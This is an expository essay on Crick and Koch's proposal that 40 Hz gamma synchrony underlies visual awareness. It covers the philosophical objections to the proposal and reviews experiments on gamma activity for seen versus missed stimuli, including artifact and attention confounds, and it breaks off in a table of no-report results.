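When you listen to a friend, neurons in area MT respond to the movement of the friend's face, neurons in V4 to its colour, and neurons in the auditory cortex to the words. Crick and Koch argued that all these neurons need a common label to show that they are responding to one person.

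Crick and Koch distinguished three types of binding. The first is built in through connections that evolution and development have laid down, as when a neuron that responds to a line joins the points along it. The second is learned through long repetition, as with the letters of a familiar alphabet. The third, transient binding, joins features in combinations that the viewer may never have seen before. The neurons for a new combination usually lack strong connections with one another, so the binding has to form quickly and then dissolve.

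Crick and Koch proposed oscillations mainly for transient binding. This limits their theory, since a person might recognise a familiar letter without a 40 Hz rhythm. Their distinction between transient and other binding resembles Roelfsema's later one between base groupings, which the brain's wiring supplies, and the slower, flexible grouping that needs attention.

### From attention to working memory

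The proposed mechanism has five steps:

1. Every object in view excites neurons in the visual areas that handle its features.
2. The brain builds a map of how conspicuous each location is, by comparing its colour, motion and depth with those of its neighbours. This map might be in the thalamus.
3. The most conspicuous location wins a competition and attracts attention.
4. Feedback makes the neurons responding to that location in V1, V4 and MT oscillate in step, at about 40 to 70 Hz.
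5. The oscillations activate working memory, which holds the bound object for a few seconds. Attention then moves to another location.

If a person sees a red square beside a green circle, attention might go to the square first. The neurons for "red" and "square" at that location would oscillate together, and the square would enter working memory, followed by the circle. Because this mechanism groups features by position, it would have more trouble with two transparent surfaces at the same place. Crick and Koch acknowledged that the brain must somehow determine which neurons should oscillate together, and called this "probably not an easy task". Shadlen and Movshon later raised the same problem as an objection to Singer's hypothesis.

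Crick and Koch cited the view that attention may move about every 60 milliseconds, which leaves time for 2.4 cycles at 40 Hz or 4.2 cycles at 70 Hz. Neurons in several areas would have to synchronize within the first cycle or two. A mathematical analysis that Koch had published with two colleagues suggested that oscillators synchronize quickly if a central unit sends feedback to all of them, but slowly if the influence has to pass along a chain. Crick and Koch therefore suggested that the rhythm might be coordinated by the thalamus or by the claustrum, a thin sheet of cells that exchanges signals with almost every area of the cortex.

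By contrast, Engel, Fries, Singer and colleagues argue in *Does Time Help to Understand Consciousness?* (1999) that the brain must bind features and separate objects before attention can select one. The cat recordings fit this order better, because the cats' neurons synchronised in response to a bar even though the cats were anaesthetised and presumably not attending to anything.

The link to memory was the most speculative part of the mechanism. Crick and Koch called the idea that oscillations preferentially activate working memory "very attractive", but said it had "no experimental support". They liked the idea partly because the brain can probably sustain only a few distinct oscillations at once, which might explain why people can attend to so little at a time.

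Nobody knew how the brain holds something in working memory for a few seconds. It might temporarily strengthen some synapses, or neurons might keep firing, either by themselves or because they excite one another in a loop. In one experiment, about 15 per cent of the neurons in a high-level visual area of monkeys kept firing for 10 to 20 seconds while the animals remembered a stimulus. Crick and Koch did not know whether this firing was rhythmic, and said it might not need to be, since people can remember a task without being vividly conscious of it all the time. But if working memory can hold something without awareness, activating working memory is not enough to make a person aware of an object.

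### Working and fleeting awareness

Crick and Koch called the result of this process working awareness. It covers one attended object, or at most a few, whereas people looking at a meadow seem to see the whole meadow. If awareness were limited to those objects, vision would be like looking through a tunnel.

Crick and Koch therefore proposed, "very tentatively", a second form of awareness, called fleeting awareness. It depends on iconic memory, which holds a lot of visual detail but loses it within about half a second. Fleeting awareness would include features that the brain has bound through built-in or well-learned connections, but not new combinations of features. Attention could then select part of what iconic memory holds for working awareness. Crick and Koch warned that fleeting awareness would be hard to study and might not exist.

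This addition weakens the link between gamma and awareness, because fleeting awareness does not involve the transient binding that oscillations were supposed to provide. If fleeting awareness exists, a person can be aware of most of the meadow without 40 Hz synchrony among the neurons responding to it. Synchrony could then be necessary for working awareness but not for all visual awareness.

### The tests they proposed

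Crick and Koch wanted basic facts about the oscillations: where in the cortex they occur in alert animals, how quickly they start, how long they last, and whether they really are associated with objects. They also wanted to know whether any oscillations accompany attention, and how the brain stores iconic and working memories.

Crick and Koch's most direct test used binocular rivalry. When one eye is shown horizontal stripes and the other vertical stripes, people see one set and then the other, switching every second or so, although the images don't change. Researchers had trained monkeys to report these switches by pressing keys. Most V1 neurons kept responding to the unchanging image, but some tended to change their firing with what the monkey apparently saw. A test of the proposal would measure whether synchrony changes too.

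Crick and Koch also suggested comparing responses to the same images in waking and sleeping cats, studying people under anaesthesia, and examining patients whose brain damage had impaired attention or binding. Earlier recordings had shown that V1 neurons respond in broadly the same way in waking and deep sleep, although those in the lower layers are often much less active in sleep. Those recordings predated the discovery of 40 Hz oscillations in visual cortex, so they could not show whether the rhythm disappears with awareness.

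### The argument in steps

The 1990 proposal can be restated as an argument with five premises:

1. People usually become aware of an object by attending to it.
2. Seeing an object whose combination of features is new requires transient binding among neurons in several areas.
3. The brain achieves this binding by making those neurons fire in step at 40 to 70 Hz.
4. This synchronous firing puts the object into working memory.
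5. A person is aware of an object, in the working sense, when its bound features are in working memory.

Therefore, 40 to 70 Hz synchrony among the neurons responding to an attended object makes a person aware of that object.

Only the premise about synchrony rested on the cat data, and those data concerned bars of light, not the joining of colour to shape. To support the link between awareness and memory, Crick and Koch noted that nobody had reported a conscious person who had lost every form of short-term memory. This suggests that awareness needs short-term memory, but not that everything in working memory is conscious.

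If attention binds features by raising firing rates, as Roelfsema holds, the higher rates could put the object into working memory without synchronized oscillations. Evidence against binding by synchrony would therefore refute Crick and Koch's claim about oscillations, but not their idea that awareness depends on attention and memory.

### Four strengths of claim

Saying that gamma synchrony "underlies" awareness can mean at least four things:

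| Claim | Meaning | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| It accompanies awareness | Synchrony is usually stronger when people are aware of a stimulus | Equal synchrony for seen and unseen stimuli |
| It is necessary | Awareness never occurs without it | A clear case of awareness without synchrony |
| It is sufficient | Awareness occurs whenever it does | A clear case of synchrony without awareness |
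| It explains awareness | Synchrony is the reason there is any experience | An unexplained gap between synchrony and experience |

Synchrony could be necessary for awareness but not sufficient, as oxygen is for a fire, or sufficient but not necessary. Even if it were both, occurring always and only when people were aware, it might not explain awareness, because some other process could be causing both the synchrony and the awareness.

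A neural correlate of consciousness is the smallest set of neural events sufficient for a given experience. In 1990, Crick and Koch proposed that synchrony among the right neurons is such a correlate, sufficient for working awareness in a brain that is otherwise functioning normally.

Singer's group made a weaker claim than Crick and Koch. In 1994 Singer suggested that activity may have to be sufficiently coherent to reach consciousness, and Engel and colleagues described synchrony as possibly "one of the necessary conditions" for awareness. They did not insist on 40 Hz, because neurons can synchronise without a rhythm. Their main evidence was a study of binocular rivalry in cats, in which synchrony in early visual cortex changed with what the animals apparently saw, while average firing rates did not.

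Synchrony may be necessary for consciousness and still be of little interest. The philosopher Valerie Hardcastle objected that the brain's supply of glucose and oxygen is also necessary, and that synchrony might be a remote condition of the same kind or a by-product of the real mechanism. Engel and colleagues conceded that their experiment did not show that synchrony causes perception. Showing this would require abolishing synchrony without changing anything else relevant, which they thought unlikely to happen soon in vertebrates. They pointed instead to the insect experiments, which concern the ability to tell smells apart rather than awareness.

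Another philosopher, Ian Gold, objected that every conscious perception is also bound, so an increase in synchrony might reflect binding alone. Engel and colleagues replied that binding can occur without consciousness, so researchers can in principle study the two separately. They also argued that synchrony matters for awareness because it selects some signals over others. But Gold's objection still applies to rivalry, in which the pattern the animal sees is also the one whose parts its brain has to bind. A better test would compare synchrony for the same bound stimulus when a person is aware of it and when they are not.

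Engel and Singer later proposed a broader role for synchrony in *Temporal binding and the neural correlates of sensory awareness* (2001), suggesting that it may contribute to arousal, perceptual integration, attention and working memory. This makes synchrony harder to interpret as a sign of awareness. A person who sees a faint stimulus may also be more alert, attend to it more and remember it better, and any of these could increase synchrony.

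The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás proposed that the rhythm depends on loops between the thalamus and the cortex. According to Revonsuo and Newman's summary of a 1996 chapter by Llinás and Denis Paré, one type of loop activates the sensory fragments of an experience, and another binds them together by providing a shared "temporal context". On this account, gamma within one patch of cortex would not be sufficient for awareness, but the two loops oscillating together might be. The proposal is therefore closest to a claim of sufficiency, though for a more specific event than 40 Hz synchrony in general.

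The three theories also predict different results. If the thalamus were disconnected from the cortex, Llinás's rhythm should fail, whereas Singer's should largely survive because it relies mainly on connections within the cortex. Crick and Koch's theory predicts that withdrawing attention from an object should reduce synchrony among the neurons that respond to it.

### Why should oscillations produce experience?

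The best-known philosophical objection came from Chalmers's *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), which separates what he calls the easy problems of consciousness from the hard problem. The easy problems concern what the brain does, such as combining information, directing attention and producing reports. They may take a century or more to solve, but scientists know that a solution would be a mechanism that performs the function. The hard problem is why any of this comes with experience.

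Suppose researchers proved that 40 Hz synchrony binds red to a square and puts the red square into working memory. That would explain how a person can describe the square, reach for it and remember it, but not why the person also experiences red. According to Chalmers, Crick and Koch's theory assumes that binding and storage go with experience, so it cannot explain the connection. If we knew why binding and storage produce experience, the oscillations would only add detail.

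Chalmers accepts that Crick and Koch were probably not trying to solve the hard problem. He quotes a 1992 interview in which Koch says subjective feelings "may not have a scientific solution" and proposes to study visual awareness instead. Koch's example is a person looking at a cappuccino, who can say there is a cup with liquid in it and reach to take it. Awareness in this sense is an ability, so a mechanism could explain it.

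Scientific American (1995) printed a shorter version of the objection with a reply by Crick and Koch. They recommended finding the neural correlates first, hoping these would offer insights into the hard problem. They also thought they could explain why experiences are private. To describe a colour, the brain has to translate the activity of visual neurons into activity that controls speech. The translation preserves differences between colours, so a person can say that red is not orange, but it loses the exact pattern of activity that goes with seeing red.

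Crick and Koch gave a similar answer to a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Chalmers argues that she does not know what it is like to see red, so the physical facts leave something out. Crick and Koch reply that neurons in Mary's brain have represented words and ideas about colour but never colour itself.

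This explains why Mary's knowledge differs from that of someone who has seen red, but it assumes that representing red comes with an experience, so it does not answer Chalmers. In their reply, which does not involve oscillations, Crick and Koch admitted that it seemed harder to say why people have experiences at all. They suggested that the answer might lie in meaning, which neurons for a face could acquire through their connections to neurons for a name, a voice and memories of the person.

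When Martin Kurthen raised a similar objection, that recordings can explain only conscious behaviour, Engel and colleagues conceded even more. They were willing to speak of neural correlates of "conscious behavior" instead of consciousness. But they added that the gap between brain activity and experience rests on intuitions, which might change as science develops.

Chalmers's objection counts only against the claim that synchrony explains experience. It gives no reason to doubt that synchrony accompanies awareness, or is necessary or sufficient for it. The objection applies equally to binding by rate enhancement, and Chalmers makes similar criticisms of several psychological and neural theories, so it is not a reason to prefer any other theory of the brain to Crick and Koch's.

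### Bound features and felt unity

In *Binding and the Phenomenal Unity of Consciousness*, Revonsuo (1999) raises objections that experiments can help settle. He distinguishes two kinds of binding. Stimulus-related binding is any process by which the brain represents the parts of an external object as belonging together, whether or not the person is conscious of it. Consciousness-related binding is whatever makes an experience unified.

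A unified visual experience and a synchronised response to a stimulus can each occur without the other. In a dream, people see whole objects and characters that are not in front of them. In an anaesthetised cat, neurons synchronise in response to a single bar, but Revonsuo argues that the cat has no experience for the synchrony to unify. If he is right, this kind of synchrony is not sufficient for consciousness.

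The argument from the cats depends on how deeply unconscious they were. Crick and Koch had noted that most of the cats were only lightly anaesthetised and that their exact state of awareness was unknown, and thought that a brain under light anaesthesia might be partly conscious. The cats are therefore only a probable counterexample to the claim that 40 Hz oscillations are sufficient for visual awareness.

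Human patients provide further evidence that binding can occur without awareness. People with blindsight, caused by damage to the visual cortex, can point fairly accurately to objects they deny seeing. People with spatial neglect fail to notice things on one side. Engel and colleagues cite studies of both conditions in which unseen stimuli affected later responses, or in which patients completed patterns, as if their brains had joined the parts. Either synchrony joined them and was not sufficient for awareness, or something else did and synchrony is not the only way to bind. Crick and Koch could reply that built-in or learned connections joined the parts. The crucial evidence would be unconscious binding of a combination the person had never encountered before.

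Even complete binding of each object would not account for the unity of experience. Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, describe a person who simultaneously sees a red book and a green tree, hears birds singing, and feels faint hunger and a sharp pain in the shoulder. All of these are part of one person's experience even though they are not features of one object.

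Synchrony is poorly suited to explaining this wider unity. The neurons for the red square would fire half a cycle apart from those for the green circle, yet a viewer sees both shapes in one scene. If shared timing unified experience, the viewer should experience the two shapes separately. Some mechanism other than gamma synchrony would have to combine them into one scene.

Working memory might do this by holding several objects at once. In the same journal issue, James Newman and Anthony Grace accepted gamma as a plausible way of binding features, but only as a preliminary step. According to Revonsuo and Newman, they proposed a further process that admits bound objects into working memory and may involve rhythms below 10 Hz. Gamma would still help bind features, but the slower process would unify the whole scene.

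The neuroscientists Semir Zeki and Andreas Bartels argued that each specialised visual area produces a small consciousness of its own, of colour or of motion, and that the brain binds these together only afterwards. They cited experiments in which people perceive a change of colour and a change of motion at slightly different times. On this view, awareness of a colour does not require synchrony between areas. Engel and colleagues objected that only a whole person can be conscious, not a part of the brain, but conceded that consciousness can be partial and fragmented.

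Revonsuo and his colleagues also tested the link between gamma and unified experience directly. They used a random-dot stereogram, which looks like scattered dots until the viewer's eyes combine it in the right way and a three-dimensional shape appears. Eight people looked at it while 20 electrodes recorded their EEG. During steady viewing, power at 36 to 44 Hz did not differ significantly between seeing the dots and seeing the shape.

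In a second test, the participants pressed a button as soon as they saw the shape clearly. Power near 40 Hz was higher 300 to 500 milliseconds before the press than when they viewed a similar image that never formed a shape. The increase was at electrodes over the back and right side of the head. Revonsuo concluded that the 40 Hz activity helps construct the unified perception but does not sustain it. If so, some other neural state must correspond to continuing to see the shape, because that experience still differs from seeing dots.

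Engel and colleagues offered three explanations for the lack of a difference during steady viewing: the participants knew which shape to expect, they did not have to do anything with it, and the researchers had measured the strength of the rhythm at each electrode instead of its timing across electrodes. The third is the most important, because two areas can synchronize without either rhythm growing stronger. For the same reason, the increase before the button press is not direct evidence of synchrony between areas. With only eight participants, the researchers could also have missed a small difference during steady viewing.

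### How Crick and Koch changed their minds

By the late 1990s the 40 Hz proposal was one of many proposed neural correlates of consciousness. In *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, Chalmers wrote that it had "faded away a little" and compared the growing list to the "particle zoo" of physics. Crick and Koch had argued in 1995 that people are not directly conscious of activity in V1. That argument made the cat data less relevant to awareness, because most of the data came from the earliest visual areas.

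In 2003 Crick and Koch wrote that they no longer considered synchronised firing, including 40 Hz oscillations, sufficient for the neural correlate of consciousness. They proposed that groups of neurons form coalitions, whose members reinforce one another's activity. In their account, coalitions compete, attention favours some over others, and a person is conscious of whatever the winning coalition represents. The features of an object are bound because the neurons representing them belong to the same coalition.

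Synchrony still had a role in this account, but a smaller one. It could help a new coalition of neurons beat its competitors by making spikes more effective. Once the coalition had won, it might be able to maintain itself without synchrony, at least for a time.

They gave little argument for the change. They noted that scientists still disagreed about how common and important synchronised firing is in the cortex. They also cited calculations suggesting that its effect depends on how it acts on both the excitatory and inhibitory neurons receiving it. For example, if synchronous input excites inhibitory neurons strongly enough, it might suppress the receiving area instead of driving it.

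The new account casts doubt on whether synchrony is necessary for awareness, as well as whether it is sufficient. Crick and Koch suggested that a single bar in an empty field might provoke no real competition, so synchronised firing might not occur. People can see such a bar, so they would be aware of it without synchrony. This suggestion is hard to reconcile with the recordings that had inspired the theory in 1990, in which synchrony was strongest for this kind of stimulus. It fits Revonsuo's results much better, since the 40 Hz activity rose before people saw the shape and was no stronger afterwards than when they saw only dots.

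Crick and Koch left open what makes a winning coalition conscious. They thought its activity might have to cross a threshold and stay above it, through a sustained high firing rate, bursts of spikes or some form of synchrony. Consciousness might also depend on a particular type of cell, such as those that send signals from the back of the cortex to the front. They had earlier treated synchrony as the central mechanism, but now considered it one of several possibilities.

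Singer still connects synchrony with consciousness but has narrowed the claim. In a later chapter, *The contribution of the neurosciences to theories of consciousness*, he writes that a local increase in gamma synchrony probably makes signals more conspicuous to other areas and is not itself a correlate of consciousness. Synchrony is too common in the brain for its presence alone to distinguish conscious from unconscious processing, so he proposes that the difference lies in how far the synchrony extends, how precise it is and how stable it remains. The narrower claim is easier to test in people, but it requires widespread synchrony, and gamma synchrony in visual cortex usually fades within a few millimetres.

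In 1998 Koch also bet Chalmers a crate of wine that scientists would locate the basis of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025) recounts that Koch conceded on stage in New York in 2023 and handed Chalmers a bottle of Madeira. The bet covered any neural basis of consciousness, so losing it did not count against gamma specifically. But the results that supported his concession came from a test of two newer theories, one of which had predicted sustained gamma synchrony at the back of the brain.

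## Gamma activity when a stimulus is seen and when it is missed

Crick and Koch's proposal predicts that gamma synchrony will be stronger when people see a stimulus than when they miss it. Researchers test such predictions with the contrastive method, in which they keep the stimulus the same, sort the trials by what the participant perceived, and compare brain activity between them. *Oscillatory Correlates of Visual Consciousness* (Gallotto, Sack and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple version in which the experimenter shows a pattern so faint that the participant detects it about half the time. Because the pattern is the same on every trial, it cannot explain a consistent difference in brain activity between seen and missed trials.

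Many contrastive experiments are less strict. In binocular rivalry, the image stays the same while perception changes, but the participant is always seeing something. In masking, a pattern shown just before or after a word stops people from seeing the word. Experimenters often control visibility by adjusting the mask, so the displays differ.

Even a strict comparison of seen and missed trials picks up everything that differs between them. Gallotto and colleagues divide these differences into prerequisites, substrates and consequences of an experience. Someone may notice a faint pattern because she is paying attention, which is a prerequisite. Remembering the pattern and preparing to report it are consequences. Only the substrate, the activity that corresponds to the experience itself, is a neural correlate of consciousness.

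### Rivalry in squinting cats

Singer's group studied rivalry in awake cats with a squint. The brain of such a cat suppresses one eye's image at any given moment to avoid double vision, so the two eyes compete even when they receive matching images. When a cat watches moving stripes, its eyes reflexively follow them, jump back and follow them again. *Conditions of perceptual selection and suppression during interocular rivalry in strabismic and normal cats* describes how researchers used this reflex to infer which eye's stripes a cat was seeing, since the cat could not report this by pressing a key.

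Fries, Roelfsema and colleagues recorded from the primary visual cortex of these cats in *Synchronization of oscillatory responses in visual cortex correlates with perception in interocular rivalry* (1997). When they showed a stimulus to one eye, the neurons responding to it synchronised in a gamma rhythm. They then showed a competing stimulus to the other eye. Synchrony increased among neurons responding to the stimulus that the cat continued to see and decreased among those responding to the suppressed stimulus. Firing rates did not change. Fries and colleagues suggested that, at early stages of vision, synchrony determines which signals an animal perceives.

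Shadlen and Movshon object that the researchers did not measure perception and neural activity at the same time, or with similar stimuli. The researchers used eye movements to establish when one eye reliably dominated, and assumed that it also dominated during the recordings. Occasional errors in this assumption would have weakened the effect rather than created it. The greater danger is that, if the same eye always supplies the "seen" stimulus, a lasting difference between the two eyes' connections could look like an effect of perception.

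Firing rates can also follow perception. Nikos Logothetis and his colleagues recorded from monkeys that reported which eye's image they saw, and found neurons in several visual areas whose firing rates changed with the report. The result from the cats therefore means, at most, that synchrony alone distinguishes seen from missed stimuli at an early stage, before the difference appears in firing rates elsewhere.

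### Illusory triangles and upside-down faces

The early evidence in people came from scalp EEG. Catherine Tallon-Baudry and her colleagues (1996) showed participants three notched discs, which produce an illusory triangle when the notches face each other but not when they face outwards. They also showed them a triangle with real edges.

The researchers found two bursts of activity near 40 Hz. The first came about 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, at nearly the same phase on every trial, and did not depend on whether there was a triangle. The second came at about 280 milliseconds and was stronger for both kinds of triangle than when there was no triangle. Its phase varied between trials, which is why activity like this is called induced gamma. Averaging the raw recordings would have cancelled it out, so the researchers measured the strength of the rhythm on each trial before averaging.

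Eugenio Rodriguez and his colleagues (1999) looked for synchrony between distant electrodes. They used high-contrast pictures that people easily recognise as faces when upright but tend to see as meaningless shapes when upside down. According to *Can Computers Become Conscious and Overcome Humans?*, long-distance synchrony at about 40 Hz appeared roughly 200 milliseconds after an upright face and was absent when the picture was inverted. The synchrony then disappeared briefly and returned when the participant pressed a button.

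Binding by synchrony predicts both results, since the viewer must combine separate parts to see the triangle or the face. The results are weaker evidence about awareness, because people who see no triangle still see three discs, and people who see no face still see black and white patches. Synchrony also occurred during the button press, so gamma can accompany the response as well as the perception.

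### Words that people saw or missed

Melloni, Molina and colleagues, including Singer and Rodriguez, came closer to testing awareness in *Synchronization of Neural Activity across Cortical Areas Correlates with Conscious Perception* (2007), because their participants did not see some of the stimuli at all. A word flashed up between masks, which left it visible on some trials and hid it on others. After a delay, participants decided whether a second word matched the first.

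Visible and invisible words produced similar increases in local gamma, but only visible words briefly increased gamma synchrony between widely separated electrodes. Melloni and colleagues proposed that this early, widespread synchrony gives a stimulus access to consciousness. If unseen words produce as much local gamma as seen ones, local gamma cannot be sufficient for awareness. The result therefore supports Singer's later view that the extent of the synchrony matters more than its presence.

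After visible words, slow theta oscillations also strengthened over the front of the head while participants remembered the word, and gamma power and synchrony rose again just before the second word appeared. These later changes are easy to explain as consequences of seeing, because only a participant who has read the first word has something to remember and compare. The early synchrony is harder to explain this way, but attention could still have contributed to it.

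Ten epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted inside their skulls viewed briefly flashed words, some of them masked. Gamma power increased even for masked words, and much more for visible ones, as in many studies of high-gamma activity. But the long-distance synchrony that distinguished visible words was in the beta range, below gamma. If both results are right, awareness of a word may involve widespread synchrony that need not be at 40 Hz.

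### Bursts before a switch in rivalry

Doesburg, Green and colleagues (2009), in *Rhythms of Consciousness*, recorded EEG from nine people who pressed buttons to report which of two rival patterns they saw. Each pattern dominated for an average of 0.8 seconds. Gamma power between 35 and 45 Hz peaked twice, 540 to 600 milliseconds and 220 to 280 milliseconds before a button press. The later peak came at about the time perception should have changed, given how long people take to respond to a simple visual event.

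The researchers estimated where in the brain the bursts came from. Both bursts involved prefrontal and parietal areas, and activity was synchronized between many pairs of these areas. Only the later burst involved the right inferior temporal cortex, which helps process complex patterns, and the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand used to press the button. Doesburg and colleagues conclude that a widespread gamma network forms and dissolves in time with a theta rhythm of 4 to 7 Hz, and that each theta cycle allows at most one new experience.

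The timing of the two bursts fits this theory only loosely. Their midpoints are 320 milliseconds apart, a rate of about three bursts a second, which is slower than theta. A separate analysis supports the theory better, because in four areas the strength of gamma varied with the phase of a 6 Hz rhythm.

The way the researchers tested the bursts is a bigger problem. They picked out the bursts and the dip between them, then used the same recordings to compare each burst with the dip. Random fluctuations also have peaks and dips, so this comparison would tend to find a difference even in noise. The researchers also didn't compare these switches with ones caused by changing the image itself, so the later burst could reflect a decision to press the button as much as a new experience.

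### Eye movements and tense muscles

All of these human studies except the one with implanted electrodes relied on scalp EEG, and in 2008 Shlomit Yuval-Greenberg and her colleagues showed that a common gamma signal in such recordings could come from the eyes. People make tiny involuntary eye movements, called microsaccades, even when they stare at a fixed point. By tracking the eyes during EEG recordings, the researchers found that microsaccades could account for a gamma burst that many laboratories had attributed to the visual cortex. The false signal arises as follows:

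1. Microsaccades become rarer just after a picture appears, and then more frequent about 200 to 300 milliseconds later.
2. Each one produces a sharp voltage spike as the eye muscles contract, which adds power at many frequencies, including gamma.
3. An EEG channel records the voltage difference between an electrode and a reference, which is often the nose or the average of all the electrodes. A spike that reaches the reference therefore enters every channel, including those over the visual cortex.
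4. The exact time of the microsaccade varies between trials, so the result looks like induced gamma.

The number and timing of microsaccades also depend on the picture, so the false signal can differ between experimental conditions. Sedley and Cunningham (2013) excluded EEG studies vulnerable to this problem from their review, *Do cortical gamma oscillations promote or suppress perception?*

Microsaccades could explain Tallon-Baudry's later burst, which came at about the right time, although it covered a narrower range of frequencies than they usually produce. They could also explain Rodriguez's synchrony, since a spike in the reference enters distant channels at the same instant and makes them look synchronous. They explain Melloni's results with words less well. Extra microsaccades after visible words should have increased local gamma power as well as synchrony, but local power rose about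 equally for visible and invisible words.

The problem does not affect the recordings from cats and monkeys, which used electrodes inside the cortex. Sedley and Cunningham also consider MEG studies safe, along with studies that estimate where in the brain a signal originates. Doesburg and colleagues defend their own results this way, arguing that their method should locate a signal from the eyes at the eyes. This is reasonable, but two of their sources were at the very front of the brain, a few centimetres above the eyes, and locating signals from scalp recordings is imprecise.

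Muscles in the scalp, face and neck are another source of false gamma. Emma Whitham and her colleagues (2007) showed this by recording EEG from awake volunteers before and after a drug temporarily paralysed them. They kept the drug out of one arm so that the volunteers could still respond during mental tasks. Paralysis removed most of the electrical power above about 20 Hz, so most of that power must have come from muscles. The volunteers were still conscious and thinking, so ordinary scalp gamma is a poor measure of consciousness or thought.

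Muscle activity is most problematic in studies that compare overall gamma strength between states, since people may tense their faces when a task is hard or when they are about to respond. It is less of a problem for a brief, localised difference between stimuli shown in random order, because participants cannot tense in advance for one kind of stimulus. Muscle activity can also contaminate MEG, but electrodes inside the brain pick up much less of it, as with eye movements.

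### One pattern or two across the hemispheres

Costa, Duarte and colleagues (2017), in *Interhemispheric Binding of Ambiguous Visual Motion Is Associated with Changes in Beta Oscillatory Activity*, tested binding with an unchanging display that people could see in two ways. Miguel Castelo-Branco, one of the researchers, had run the plaid experiment that produced the best evidence for binding by synchrony in cats. The display showed slanted moving lines, with the left half mirroring the right like the two sides of a roof. People see either a single pattern moving down or two separate surfaces moving inwards. Each half of the display reaches a different hemisphere, so if synchrony binds the two halves, the hemispheres should be more synchronous when people see one pattern.

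Twenty-one people watched the display and held down a button to show what they saw. They saw one pattern 77 per cent of the time, in periods averaging about 8 seconds, and two surfaces in periods averaging 2.5 seconds. The researchers compared equal numbers of one-second recordings from each state.

They had to separate real synchrony from the false kind that arises when one source reaches several electrodes. For this they used imaginary coherence, which in their version amounts to

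S = |(1/N) Σ sin(φ₁ − φ₂)|

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the phases at two electrodes and N is the number of observations. A single source reaches both electrodes at the same moment, so the phase difference is 0 and contributes nothing, because sin 0 = 0. A steady lag of a twelfth of a cycle, about 2 milliseconds at 40 Hz, gives sin 30° = 0.5. But this measure also discards real synchrony with no lag, which is what Engel and his colleagues had found between the hemispheres of cats. Costa and colleagues therefore also used ordinary phase synchrony, which includes it.

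Gamma synchrony between the hemispheres was similar in the two states by both measures. Around switches in perception, the differences in imaginary coherence were below 10 per cent, lasted less than a tenth of a second and followed no clear pattern. Estimates of the sources inside the brain showed no difference in gamma synchrony either.

Beta power (about 12 to 23 Hz) was higher when people saw one pattern, especially over the right parietal cortex. That difference disappeared when the researchers added moving dots that made the display unambiguous, although people still saw either one pattern or two. Beta power therefore seems to reflect how the brain resolves an ambiguity rather than whether it has bound the two halves.

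Scalp EEG could miss synchrony among small groups of neurons, so the experiment does not rule out all binding by gamma. It does count against the large-scale synchrony that Rodriguez's study seemed to show. Some contrary evidence comes from a similar task, in which people can see flashing lights move across the midline. Daniel Strüber and his colleagues (2014) applied weak alternating currents, out of phase, to the two hemispheres, and this changed what people saw. But Costa and colleagues point out that the currents may have altered how often perception switched without affecting binding.

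None of this bears directly on Crick and Koch's claim about awareness, because the participants were conscious of the lines in both states.

### Attention and expectation

Attention can create a difference between seen and missed stimuli even if gamma has nothing to do with seeing. Suppose a person pays attention on half of 100 trials, and gamma strength is 10 units on those trials and 6 on the rest, whether or not she sees the stimulus. She sees it on 40 of the 50 attended trials and on 10 of the 50 unattended ones:

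| | Attended trials | Unattended trials | Average gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 40 | 10 | 9.2 |
| Missed | 10 | 40 | 6.8 |

An experimenter who sorted the trials only by whether the stimulus was seen would find 35 per cent more gamma activity on the seen trials, and might wrongly conclude that gamma accompanies awareness.

Wyart and Tallon-Baudry (2008) tried to separate the effects of attention and awareness on gamma by varying attention and visibility independently in an MEG experiment. Gallotto and colleagues report that mid-range gamma was related to seeing the stimulus, while higher-frequency gamma was related to attention. This is some of the better evidence for a link between gamma and awareness, because the experiment accounted for attention and used a method less affected by eye movements. However, participants still had to report what they saw.

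Expectation causes a similar problem, because people see an object more easily if they know what to look for, and the expectation itself can change brain activity. Jaan Aru and his colleagues (2012) used this effect in epilepsy patients with electrodes over higher visual areas. In earlier recordings of this kind, gamma at sites responsive to particular categories, such as faces, had increased when patients saw the picture. But experimenters had usually made pictures visible by making them clearer, which also gives the visual cortex more information.

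Aru and his colleagues therefore made degraded pictures easier to see in two ways. On some trials they reduced the degradation, and on others they used pictures that the patient had seen before. Both changes improved visibility by about the same amount. If gamma corresponds to seeing, it should have increased in both cases, but it increased only when the picture was clearer. The researchers concluded that gamma reflects the sensory evidence that comes before awareness.

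This result is strong evidence against the earlier interpretation of those recordings, and eye movements and muscle activity are unlikely to explain it. It is weaker evidence against Crick and Koch's proposal, because the increase covered a wide range, about 50 to 140 Hz, and lasted hundreds of milliseconds, so it was probably high-gamma activity that tracked firing rather than a 40 Hz rhythm. The result also concerns the strength of gamma at each site rather than synchrony between sites.

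An increase in gamma might even help to suppress a stimulus. Sedley and Cunningham point out that gamma depends on inhibitory neurons, and that a signal that suppressed irrelevant details would also appear whenever there was a stimulus to process. If a contrastive experiment finds more gamma on seen trials, the result therefore doesn't show whether gamma helps the person see the object or helps the brain ignore everything else.

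### Shapes that nobody had to report

Asking people what they saw introduces another difference between seen and missed stimuli. In a 2003 study by Tallon-Baudry, a picture of a hidden Dalmatian produced gamma only once people could see the dog. But only those who could see it had to judge which way it was facing. Requiring a button press on every trial does not solve this, because only people who have seen the stimulus can remember it and use it to choose their answer.

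Pitts, Padwal and colleagues (2014), in *Gamma band activity and the P3 reflect post-perceptual processes, not visual awareness*, separated seeing from using what is seen. Their display was a grid of 400 short lines inside a ring of red discs. Every second or so the lines changed direction for 300 milliseconds. Half the time they formed a random arrangement, and otherwise they formed a square or, less often, a diamond. The display was the same in all three phases of the experiment:

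1. Participants looked for an occasional dim disc in the ring. Nobody told them about the shapes, and afterwards a questionnaire revealed that 16 of the 32 had not noticed the squares.
2. They did the same task again. The questionnaire had alerted them to the shapes, and now all of them noticed the squares.
3. They ignored the ring and looked for diamonds, which made the shapes relevant to the task.

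The researchers measured gamma between 30 and 40 Hz over the back of the head, about 400 milliseconds after the lines changed. They analysed responses to the squares, which never required a button press. The table gives the extra gamma for squares compared with random lines, in microvolts:

| Phase | People who missed the squares in phase 1 | People who noticed them in phase 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shapes irrelevant | −0.019 | −0.005 |
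| 2. Shapes irrelevant, everyone noticed them | 0.023 | −0.017 |
| 3. Shapes relevant | 0.290 | 0.194 |

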